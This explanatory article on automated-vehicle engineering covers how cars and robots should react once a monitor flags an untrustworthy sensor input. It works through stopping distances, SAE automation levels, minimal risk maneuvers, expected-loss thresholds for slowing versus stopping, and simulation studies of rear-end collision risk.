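# What automated vehicles, aircraft and robots should do after detecting an anomalous input

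## What has to happen after a system detects an input it cannot trust?

Automated cars, aircraft and robots act on sensor data that is sometimes unreliable, as when mud covers a camera lens or two airspeed probes disagree. Many therefore carry a monitor, which is a program or circuit that checks incoming data and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An anomalous input is sensor data that a monitor flags as faulty, inconsistent, manipulated or unlike what the system was designed for. The fallback is the maneuver, person or other controller that takes over when normal operation is no longer justified. An alarm alone makes nobody safer, so any safety benefit has to come from the fallback.

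### One alarm at 100 km/h

A car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under defined conditions. A neural network finds vehicles and lane markings in images from a camera behind the windscreen. A monitor checks whether those images still resemble the network's training images, and it now raises an alarm.

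Detecting an anomalous input does not identify its cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the ways an input can become out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data used to train a learned component. A camera may produce blurred images, its mounting may degrade and vibrate, or there may be more fog than the designers anticipated. The camera may also be working properly while the scene is unfamiliar. For example, a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (roads, weather, speed, time of day) its makers designed it for, and the car probably should not be driving there at all. A network can also fail to recognize a rare sign well inside the ODD because its training data included only a handful of images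 of that sign, but this problem may be over in two seconds.

Detectors raise false alarms and take time to detect real anomalies. The system's reaction therefore has to be tolerable if the alarm is false and quick enough if the anomaly is real.

Next comes the decision. It depends on which other sensors still work, whether a person is ready to drive, and what the traffic behind is doing. The options are few:

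- continue with caution, relying more on the remaining sensors and watching whether the problem passes;
- degrade, for instance by driving more slowly or giving up lane changes;
- stop, in the lane or somewhere better;
- hand over to a person, on board or far away;
- switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, an arrangement known as runtime assurance.

Hodge and colleagues say that developers should specify the immediate response to an alert, a way to assess the alert's impact and the steps to fix the problem before the system goes into service. When a vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h, there is no time to work out a policy after an alert.

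A real response often combines several options. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), the usual source of vocabulary for road vehicles, includes two such examples. In the first, which resembles the opening car example, a radar fails and the automated driving system (ADS) can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The ADS issues a takeover request, which asks a person to resume control, and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. In the second, the lane markings fade for a short stretch and the ADS continues by following the vehicle ahead and a digital map. When the markings disappear again for longer, it asks the person to take over. The same anomaly can therefore justify continuing at first and handing over control a little later.

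### How far the car travels before it stands still

Suppose the decision is to stop. Let v be the speed, t the time that passes before the brakes bite, and a the deceleration after that. During t the car covers v·t. Braking from v to zero takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

For the car in the opening example, v is 27.8 m/s. If one second passes between the first bad image and the braking, including the monitor's delay, the decision and the brakes' response, and the car then decelerates at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, then d = 27.8 + 96.5, or about 124 meters. The car takes almost 8 seconds to cover that distance. Braking twice as hard shortens it to about 76 meters but gives the driver behind less time to react. Each extra tenth of a second of delay before braking adds 2.8 meters,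 and the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

Even if the vehicle decides to stop, it has to drive without the camera for the 8 seconds that stopping takes, staying in its lane and detecting obstacles with whatever the anomaly has left intact.

The sequence ends in one of several states. A person may be driving, the car may be moving slowly under its own control, or it may be standing somewhere, possibly in the way. Recovery comes next. SAE International gives the example of a driverless delivery vehicle on a closed campus that parks at the roadside after a failure and stays there until a remote driver steers it back to its yard. A person or a system also has to decide when the camera can be trusted again. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the engineering literature, cites two textbooks as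 saying that a system that has failed safely must hold its safe state and leave it only after some additional measure, such as an external reset. Without this rule, the car would start moving again after one good image and stop at the next bad one.

### Who has to provide the fallback

SAE International's six levels of driving automation specify, among other things, who performs the fallback. At Levels 0 to 2 it is the driver, who is driving or supervising all the time. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3, a "fallback-ready user" must respond when the ADS issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the ADS must manage the fallback alone within its operational design domain (ODD). Level 5 is the same but without the restriction to an ODD.

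The current revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes Level 3 as driving automation "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" and Level 4 as driving automation "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

A person can feel an evident malfunction, such as a burst tire, but not a neural network's misreading of an image, so for most anomalous inputs the alert is the only cue the person gets. The Level 3 ADS must then be able to keep driving for at least several seconds, using the same perception that caused the alarm.

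The levels define who is supposed to act after the alarm, but not how well they will do it. In the 2021 edition, SAE International notes that a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself where the shoulder is free, but it remains Level 3 because it cannot do so where there is no shoulder, and therefore cannot guarantee the result. In the 2026 revision, SAE added an explicit statement that the document is not a safety standard.

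### Why a minimal risk condition may not be safe

At Levels 4 and 5, the fallback ends in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition (MRC). The 2021 edition defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an ADS may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle tries to reach this condition through a minimal risk maneuver (MRM). In June 2026, China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. The UN rules of that year use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of MRC.

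"Mitigated" is the more accurate word, because the SAE definition requires only that stopping be less risky than carrying on. It sets no limit on the risk that remains. Stolte and colleagues do set a limit, defining a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". They assume a threshold below which people accept the risk and above which the system counts as unsafe.

A situation can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that driving on blind carries a 1 in 100 chance of a serious crash, standing still in the middle lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance, and society tolerates 1 in 1,000,000. Stopping is then clearly the right choice, even though it does not bring the vehicle to a safe state.

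Standards bodies have not agreed on this either. Stolte and colleagues report that a 2021 draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, equates the MRC with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 keeps them apart. They favor the second reading, which seems right because a car stopped in fast traffic may have reached an MRC without being safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, are stricter still and do not count a maneuver as an MRM if it ignores the vehicle's surroundings. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions the strategy can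 be considered unsafe.

A second problem is deciding what counts as achieving the MRC. According to SAE International, the form of the MRC varies with the type and extent of the failure, and a stop in the current travel path can qualify. A worse failure therefore lowers the standard the ADS has to meet. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes splitting the term into the attainable MRC, which is the best that this ADS can achieve in its present condition, and the expected MRC, which is what a working ADS would achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

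If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best that an automated driving system (ADS) or any driver could do, because neither could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in its lane. That may be the best it can do, but it is still a failure of the ADS, because the vehicle can still drive and there is a shoulder to stop on.

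In the opening example, as in the deer collision, only the car's perception has failed. Its brakes and steering work, and the road is open.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay argues that without such a split, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular, because any system that reliably comes to some kind of stop would achieve "its" MRC, and Level 3 would cease to exist. The essay concedes that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, and gives the brake actuator as an unclear case. This difficulty matters less for anomalous inputs, because cameras and the software that interprets their output are part of the ADS by any reasonable account.

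SAE International has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for the worst cases. This is a vehicle function, outside the ADS, that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop when a catastrophic event has disabled the ADS or when a Level 3 user does not respond. The car can end up stopped in the same lane as if the ADS had stopped it, with the same risk of being hit from behind, but whether it has reached an MRC depends on which component ordered the stop.

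### Failing safe, degraded or operational

Stopping is only one acceptable way to fail. Stolte and colleagues found that engineers used "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" in conflicting senses, often without defining them. Stolte and colleagues therefore built a scheme from two quantities, operability and available performance. For a combination of faults f, the operability o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function, and −1 otherwise. The available performance p(f) is what the system can still deliver, and p_nom is what a fault-free system should deliver.

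| Regime | Condition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ p_nom | A laptop that runs on its battery during a power cut |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p(f) < p_nom | A car engine in limp-home mode, which continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | A household circuit that goes dead when its breaker trips |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | A bicycle whose only brake cable snaps on a hill |

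The label applies to a system for a particular set of faults, and it can differ between a component and the whole system. In one of their examples, two electric motors steer a car's wheels with no mechanical link to the steering wheel. If one motor develops a fault and stops applying torque, that motor has failed safely. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the required torque, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of it but enough to drive safely.

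A second example, closer to the car in the opening, is a Level 4 vehicle whose main driving software continuously produces two outputs, a normal trajectory and an emergency path that ends in a preselected MRC. A separate system called Safe Halt receives the emergency path and uses its own obstacle detection to work out how fast the car can follow it without hitting anything. A selector, which must itself be fail-operational, passes control to Safe Halt when the main software can no longer keep the vehicle safe. In the notation above, the main software has o(f) = −1, but the ADS as a whole still reaches o(f) = 0.

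The emergency path is vulnerable to anomalous inputs because it comes from the main software. If the monitor needs half a second to notice that the images have gone bad, the most recent path may already be based on bad images. The zero depends on a proof that the minimal risk condition (MRC) is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues presume this proof in a footnote and add that providing one for a given operational design domain (ODD) requires further research.

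The scheme also suits faults better than unfamiliar inputs. Its regimes presuppose that the designers specified the system sufficiently and considered its technological limits completely. They cover a broken camera, but Stolte and colleagues leave for future work the case where a working camera shows the network something the designers did not prepare for. SAE's definition of the fallback also leaves such cases unclear. It names two triggers, a system failure and an exit from the ODD, and a rare traffic sign inside the ODD is not obviously either. A designer can treat it as a failure of perception and react accordingly, which is probably the sensible reading, but the definitions do not require this.

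## When is slowing down a better response than stopping?

A monitor usually shows that a camera has become less reliable, and only rarely that it is useless. A car can respond in proportion by adjusting its speed, following distance and permitted maneuvers to the degree of doubt. The car in the opening example might slow from 100 to 80 km/h, leave a longer gap and avoid lane changes, and stop only if the evidence gets worse.

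Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, work out such a scheme in detail. Every two seconds, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images as well as text) labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the front-camera image. Software turns the labels into two numbers, the friction coefficient μ between tires and road and the "forward observability" o, which runs from 0 (the car cannot reliably perceive the road ahead) to 1. Lower friction reduces the braking and steering that the controller may count on. Lower observability lengthens the gap to the vehicle ahead:

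extra gap = (d₀ + τ·v)·(1 − o)^α

Here d₀ is a fixed distance, τ a time, v the speed and α an exponent between 0 and 1. With invented values of 5 m, 1 s and 0.5, a car at 100 km/h adds 33 meters when o is 0 and 16 meters when o is 0.75. Yang and colleagues say a moderate loss of observability adds only a little, but any α below 1 has the opposite effect, which at least errs on the side of caution.

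They tested the scheme in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the hardest test, the car followed a vehicle that braked hard to a stop. The road was dry in daylight, wet in heavy rain at night, or snowy on a clear night. Each controller drove 54 runs, and a run failed if the car left its lane or stopped too close to the vehicle ahead.

| Controller | Success, all conditions | Success on snow |
|---|---|---|
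| No safety limits | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Language model adjusts target speed and gap | 75.9% | 50% |
| Fixed limits, set for a dry road and a clear view | 81.5% | 50% |
| Limits that tighten with the conditions | 100% | 100% |

The car with fixed limits usually kept a sufficient gap, but it braked and steered too hard for the snow and slid out of its lane. The result is therefore stronger evidence for adapting to grip than for adapting to unreliable images. The test also favored the language model, because Yang and colleagues had trained it on CARLA images of the same kinds of conditions. The model had no label for mud on the lens.

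Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues did not include a deliberately slowed planner as a control. Any planner collides less if it drives more slowly, so some of the advantage may come from lower speed alone. *OnCue* (2026), which generates dangerous driving scenarios for training and testing planners, does include this control. A car that always drove slowly would also take longer to complete trips in dry weather.

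### Choosing the reaction with the lowest expected loss

Let p be the probability that perception really is faulty, given everything the car knows. Each possible reaction has a loss L(fault) if perception is faulty and a loss L(no fault) if it is fine. The rule is to choose the reaction with the lowest expected loss:

p·L(fault) + (1 − p)·L(no fault)

The losses in this table are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

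| Reaction | L(fault) | L(no fault) | Expected loss at p = 0.1% | at p = 5% | at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 30 |
| Slow down | 15.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| Stop in lane | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Slowing carries a loss of 0.2 from delay and disturbance to traffic, plus a further 15 if the fault is real. Stopping carries a loss of 2 whether or not there is a fault, mainly because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. If p is the probability that the fault is real, the expected losses are 100p for continuing, 0.2 + 15p for slowing and 2 for stopping. Slowing is therefore the best choice when p is between about 0.2% (0.2/85) and 12% (1.8/15), and stopping is best above 12%.

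A car that could only continue or stop would switch between them at p = 2%, where either choice has a loss of 2. Slowing down has a loss of 0.5 at that point, so a middle option helps most when continuing and stopping are equally bad.

An alarm usually leaves p in this middle range, even if the detector is good. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector flags 95% of faulty images and 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 faulty ones and 999 good ones, so p after a single alarm is only about 9%, and a car that stopped at every alarm would be stopping for a good image about ten times out of eleven.

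The thresholds also depend on where the vehicle is. If the harm from stopping is rated 10 instead of 2, as it might be on a crowded motorway in the dark, stopping becomes the best response only when p reaches 65%. In an empty car park, where the harm might be 0.5, the threshold is 2%. A designer who sets one alarm threshold for all roads assumes that stopping is equally dangerous everywhere.

Slowing also gives the car time to find out what is wrong, an advantage the table leaves out. At p = 5%, a car that learned the truth before acting would stop in 5% of cases and continue in the rest, for an expected loss of 0.1 instead of 0.95. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to planning. Its method samples plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much the plan would improve if the car knew which one was true. If the car would steer around a blurred object whether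 it is a bag or a box, it does not need to react to the uncertainty.

### How trusted range limits speed

When perception works at short distances but not at long ones, the stopping-distance formula gives a speed limit. The car must be able to stop within the distance d over which it trusts what it perceives. Solving d = v·t + v²/(2a) for the speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

The next table uses a delay t of 1 second. Braking at 2 m/s² is about the maximum the tires allow on Yang and colleagues' simulated snow.

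| Trusted range | Speed limit, braking at 4 m/s² | Speed limit, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 124 m | 100 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 80 m | 78 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 40 m | 52 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 20 m | 33 km/h | 26 km/h |

Halving the trusted range from 80 to 40 meters cuts the safe speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. For the same reason, a modest excess of speed matters a lot. With a trusted range of 80 meters, a car traveling at 100 km/h would brake only to about 68 km/h before reaching a stationary obstacle at the edge of that range. A narrow two-way road needs a lower speed limit because an oncoming vehicle uses up part of the distance.

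An anomaly can lengthen a vehicle's reaction time as well as shorten its sensing range. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) points out that reaction time depends on how long the vehicle's perception takes to detect and classify an object. If the network needs several blurred images to recognize a pedestrian, the vehicle will react more slowly than its specification assumes.

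Off-road driving uses the same principle. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes a planner that treats unknown space as a lethal obstacle and requires that the vehicle can always stop before entering it. Perception distance was the main limit on speed along trails. The planner also slowed the vehicle in narrow gaps based on the uncertainty in its predicted position. In earlier runs without this uncertainty-based planning, the vehicle rolled into a ditch.

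Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated what happens when the range shrinks during a drive. A car with a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches the crest of a hill, and its sensor range falls from 50 to 15 meters. It can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so a stop from the target speed takes about 25 meters. They compared three versions of one planner, with and without a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest:

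- A planner that considered only visible objects kept its speed and could not stop in time.
- A planner with an added safety filter, which checks each plan against vehicles that might be hidden, drove on normally for two seconds and then braked as in an emergency, whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again.
- A planner that took its own future view into account slowed down before the crest and could stop without the filter's help.

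The demonstration covers one lane and assumes perfect perception of everything in view. Nyberg and colleagues suggest relaxing the perception assumption by treating the outer margin of the field of view as hidden, which amounts to using a trusted range.

### Keeping the car from switching back and forth

Any rule with a sharp threshold can make a vehicle alternate between braking and accelerating, as the filtered planner did. The planner that slowed in advance avoided this because the shape of the road was known. A map can't predict where mud will hit a lens, so a car needs other ways to keep its reactions steady.

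One way to keep the car from switching back and forth is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. A thermostat does this when it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Suppose the car starts to stop whenever p exceeds 12%, and its estimate wobbles between 10% and 14%. With a single threshold, the car would brake, drive on and brake again, which is worse for the traffic behind than if it kept braking or kept driving. With hysteresis, it would abandon the stop only if p fell below, for example, 3%. It might also slow down at 0.3% but return to full speed only below 0.05%. The drawback is some unnecessary slow driving, but the loss from that in the example above is only 0.2, compared with 100 for continuing with a real fault. Requiring an external reset after a stop is an extreme form of hysteresis, in which no reading from the monitor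 can restart the car.

The other method is a persistence check, in which the car reacts only if the alarm lasts. If a camera takes ten images a second and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. If these errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. They usually are not independent, because an unfamiliar but harmless scene stays in view for several seconds and can trigger a false alarm in every image.

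Persistence checks also add delay, and an extra half second lowers the speed limit for a trusted range of 80 meters from 78 to 72 km/h. It therefore makes sense to react mildly at once and require persistence only for drastic reactions. With the detector described above, one alarm puts p at 9%, which is enough to justify slowing down, while a second, independent alarm would raise it to about 90% and justify a stop.

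### Restricting the operational design domain while driving

Engineers can define in advance a smaller set of conditions in which a weakened vehicle may drive, instead of computing a new speed from moment to moment. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the vehicle keep a representation of its operational design domain (ODD) while driving and adjust it to its current capabilities. Colwell implemented this on the university's research vehicle. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a sensor failure that shortens the detection range, so the vehicle can drive in only part of its ODD. By the table above, a car with 40 meters of trusted range could continue on a street with a 50 km/h limit but would have to leave the motorway.

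Restrictions can apply to maneuvers as well as roads. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a central monitor that collects quality reports from a research vehicle's components and passes the result to the software that chooses the vehicle's behavior. The vehicle should then perform only the maneuvers it is still capable of. If the sensor covering the left rear fails, the vehicle can stay in its lane but should not move into the lane on its left.

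Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, build this distinction into a method for designing Level 4 vehicles, which checks whether a capability survives a fault and whether it survives in the direction where the vehicle needs it. They point out that a car that has to keep driving after a fault may need different hardware from one that only has to complete a minimal risk maneuver (MRM). The manufacturer therefore has to pay in advance for the option of slowing down. With the illustrative losses above, a car whose backup sensors can support only a stop would have to stop at p = 5%, with an expected loss of 2 rather than the 0.95 expected from slowing down.

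Mut, Sauter and colleagues, in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, apply the idea to partly failed brakes. The vehicle looks for new limits within which it can still drive safely, such as a lower top speed or a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, and performs an MRM only if it finds none. For example, a car whose maximum braking falls from 4 to 2 m/s² can keep its stopping distance at 124 meters by slowing from 100 to 73 km/h. They argue that driving on can be safer than stopping somewhere unknown or dangerous, but offer no data to support this.

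*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) tested restrictions worked out during operation on a simulated autonomous ship among crewed vessels. The software models the probability that one traffic situation will lead to another. When conditions leave the ODD and the model predicts that the ship will break a safety requirement, the software rules out the most dangerous situation, recalculates, and repeats this for up to four situations. This worked in 14 of 20 variants, all of which broke a requirement without the adaptation. But the requirements were very weak. One allowed a probability of up to 95% that the ship would come close to a catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations, so the formal guarantee provides very little assurance of safety.

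### Feeding uncertainty into the planner

The methods so far adjust limits from outside the planner. A perception system can also send estimates of its uncertainty directly to the software that chooses the path. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines the risk that the object detector is performing poorly with the risk of a collision in one score. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448. The decision-making software uses the score to reduce the risk while driving. Peng and colleagues tested the system with real hardware connected to simulated traffic.

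A single score can be the same for a doubtful image on an empty road and a clear image of a truck pulling out, even though these call for different reactions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Probabilistic Risk Quantification of SOTIF for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate both the risk of violating safety constraints and the expected severity, which are closer to the p and L of the expected-loss rule.

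*SUPER-AD* (2025) accounts for uncertainty when choosing a path. Its planner gives each patch of ground a safety score, moves the score toward a neutral 0.5 where perception is uncertain, and rates each candidate path by its least safe patch. A path through one very uncertain patch therefore rates poorly even if the rest is clear.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares how one planner performs with two programs that predict how other road users will move. The programs share a design, but only one accounts for how sure perception is about what each object is. In simulated driving on the nuPlan benchmark, with predictions 8 seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 out of 1 with the uncertainty-aware program and 0.55 with the other. The average time to collision was 2.52 seconds with the uncertainty-aware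 program and 1.19 seconds with the other.

The difference in score is well outside the reported error, but the difference in time to collision is less than two standard errors. A simple baseline that assumes everyone keeps their current velocity scored 0.72, so the gain over it is modest. The nuPlan data also contain no uncertainty about object classes, so the aware program had this information in training but not in the test. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of better-calibrated predictions more than the benefit of passing on uncertainty as it arises.

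### Objections to graded reactions

All these methods rely on an estimate of uncertainty, which may be poorly calibrated, so that events given a 5% probability do not happen 5% of the time. Shah and colleagues examined this by multiplying the predicted uncertainty by factors from 1/4 to 5. With the uncertainty-aware program, cutting the uncertainty to a quarter let the car make more progress (0.70 instead of 0.60 of an expert's) but shortened the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. Multiplying it by 5 lowered the overall score from 0.73 to 0.64 and also shortened the time to collision. With the other program the results varied erratically, so no simple rescaling could correct its estimates.

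A car that chooses among a few reactions is less sensitive to such errors than a planner that uses the exact numbers. In the worked example, slowing is best when p is between 0.24% and 12%. If the true p is 1.7%, the monitor's estimate could therefore be seven times too high or too low without changing the car's reaction. Calibration methods with formal guarantees can also reduce the errors, but they rely on their own assumptions.

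A harder problem is that a confident error triggers no reaction. Hodge and colleagues describe gaps inside the region a network is supposed to have learned, such as a traffic sign it never learned because its developers tuned training for the best overall score. If the network confidently misreads such a sign, p stays near zero and the car continues at full speed.

A vehicle may also fail to brake even when it perceives a hazard correctly. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines driving models that reason about a scene in words and then output a trajectory. In 24 pairs of simulated scenes, identical except for an added hazard, the rate of front collisions rose from about one in four runs without the hazard to about four in five with it. Of the 18 scenes that the model drove cleanly without the hazard, 13 ended in a collision when the hazard was added.

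A partial solution is to set some limits that do not depend on the network's confidence. For example, separate software can enforce a speed limit based on range, and a second kind of sensor can reveal an error in a high-confidence camera result. These measures help only if at least one sensor detects the obstacle in time.

Slow vehicles also endanger others. If a car is doing 52 km/h on a motorway where traffic moves at 100, a driver 100 meters behind has about 7 seconds before impact if neither changes speed. If the car is stationary, that driver has less than 4 seconds. Slowing is therefore less dangerous than stopping, but the danger lasts as long as the car stays on the road. Fog slows everyone, so a car doing 52 km/h may fit in well, but a dirty lens in clear weather slows only one car, which other drivers have no reason to expect. The expected-loss rule can account for this if the losses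 include harm to other people and grow with the difference in speed. With a clear road behind, slowing may be best for several minutes. In dense, fast traffic, the same 40 meters of trusted range may justify driving slowly only as far as the next exit or shoulder.

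## How does an automated car bring itself to a stop, and is the stop safe?

On a fast, crowded motorway, a car whose view is reliable for only 40 meters has to leave the road or stop on it. If nobody on board is ready to drive, it does this through a minimal risk maneuver (MRM). Braking is relatively easy, and the danger depends mostly on where the car stops and whether it perceives its surroundings correctly on the way there.

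### From the alarm to standstill

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle in the EU. It requires an MRM when the ADS reaches the edge of its operational design domain, when a failure prevents it from performing the driving task, and after a traffic accident. Passengers must also be able to request one. A strange camera image is not in itself one of these triggers, but the ADS must also evaluate whether it can still perform the entire driving task, and a monitor's alarm would naturally feed into that evaluation. If a fault does not significantly compromise performance, the ADS only has to "respond safely", which could include slowing down.

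The ADS then chooses where to stop. Under the regulation, this should be the "safest possible place", taking into account traffic and the road. On a motorway, the ADS might choose between the current lane, the hard shoulder and the next exit. It needs working sensors to check that no broken-down van is standing on the shoulder, because a map can show only that the shoulder exists.

Next, the ADS needs a trajectory, meaning a path and a speed at each point along it. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) uses a fifth-order polynomial for the path from the middle of the lane to the middle of the shoulder. Its six coefficients are enough to fix the car's sideways position, speed and acceleration at both ends, so the car can leave its lane and settle on the shoulder smoothly. A controller then predicts the car's motion 0.3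 seconds ahead in 0.01-second steps and picks the steering and braking that best follow the path within the car's limits.

EU rules require the ADS to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. This limit protects people inside the vehicle and those behind it. In normal driving, a vehicle carrying standing or unrestrained passengers must stay below 2.4 m/s² unless traffic rules specify otherwise. From 50 km/h, a driverless shuttle needs 40 meters to stop at 2.4 m/s² and 24 meters at 4 m/s².

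The car must also signal its intention to passengers and other road users, for instance with its hazard lights. Once stopped, it may leave the minimal risk condition (MRC) only after its own checks or a human operator confirms that the cause is gone. The discussion of remote help below covers where the operator sits and what they can see.

### Straight stop, in-lane stop and shoulder stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) classifies MRMs in ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024). The standard sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest types, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). Stopping on the shoulder is more demanding, and this first part of the standard has no test for it.

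| Maneuver | What the car must sense | What it must steer | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Its own speed and, if possible, obstacles ahead | Nothing beyond holding the wheel straight | Drifting out of the lane; a collision from behind |
| In-lane stop | The course of the lane and obstacles ahead | A path along the lane | A collision from behind, during and after braking |
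| Shoulder stop | All of that, plus traffic in any lane it crosses and free space on the shoulder | One or more lane changes | A collision while crossing; an obstacle on the shoulder; traffic passing close by |

Stopping in a straight line works only on a straight road. A car braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² travels 96.5 meters before stopping. If it goes straight for a distance s while the road curves with radius R, it ends up about s²/(2R) to the side. On a gentle curve with a radius of 1,000 meters, that is 4.7 meters, more than the width of a lane. Even on a straight road, a car pointing one degree off course when its steering freezes ends up 1.7 meters to the side over the same stopping distance.

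An in-lane stop avoids this, but the car has to locate the lane. If mud covers the camera, a radar may still detect the vehicles ahead, but it will not detect painted lines. The car then has to rely on a map, its last good estimate of the lane, or the path of the vehicle in front.

The main difficulty with stopping after a perception fault is that safer stopping places take more perception to reach, and the car's perception may now be unreliable. A car with a burst tire can still detect the shoulder but may be unable to steer there well, whereas a car with a blinded camera can still steer but may be unable to detect the shoulder.

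### Braking before or after leaving the lane

A car heading for the shoulder can brake at once or wait until it has left the lane. Lodder and colleagues simulated both options with three automated cars driving one behind another. A severe fault forced the middle car, which could brake at up to 3.5 m/s², to park on the shoulder.

| | Brakes in the lane | Brakes after leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|
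| Time to stop | 8.2 s | 10.8 s |
| Distance to stop | 118 m | 191 m |
| Time the car behind needs to close the gap left in the line | 13.9 s | 7.6 s |

The differences of 2.6 seconds and 73 meters correspond to the car continuing at 100 km/h during the lane change. Lodder and colleagues recommend braking after leaving the lane where the surroundings allow it, because this disturbs other traffic less and puts smaller sideways loads on the car.

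When a car's perception is doubtful, I expect the opposite recommendation to be right in many cases, because a car that enters the shoulder at 100 km/h needs nearly 120 meters of clear shoulder to stop.

 

A car with 40 meters of trusted range is limited to 52 km/h, as worked out earlier. It would have to brake in its lane for more than three seconds before it could safely move onto the shoulder, while the traffic behind closed in on it.

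The simulation was also limited to a straight road with an empty shoulder, and the other cars were automated and reacted smoothly. Lodder and colleagues found that the car still reached the shoulder when a fault halved the effect of the steering and, in a separate test, when the rear tires' cornering stiffness was halved. When the controller had information about the change in the tires, the car's largest deviation from the path fell by 92%, which is a good argument for diagnosing a fault as well as detecting it. These tests only covered faults in the car's handling, though, and the simulated car always had accurate information about its position.

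### The driver behind

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation mentioned earlier, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes. The result also matters for a car that stops because of a bad image. In both cases, the driver behind can't see the reason for the stop, and so has less warning than they would with a red light or a child in the road.

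Brettin and colleagues took about 186,000 starting scenes, each with one vehicle following another, from drone recordings of a straight urban street with a 50 km/h limit. They simulated the front vehicle braking and computed whether the one behind would hit it. In one model, the following driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after a fixed reaction time. In the other, the "intelligent driver model", the driver adjusts braking to the gap and the difference in speed, and often brakes more gently at first. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision, with the constant-braking model first in each cell.

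| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% / 0.9% | 0.01% / 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% / 8.7% | 1.1% / 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% / 46.7% | 6.2% / 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% / 73.1% | 19.1% / 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% / 86.1% | 37.4% / 82.6% |

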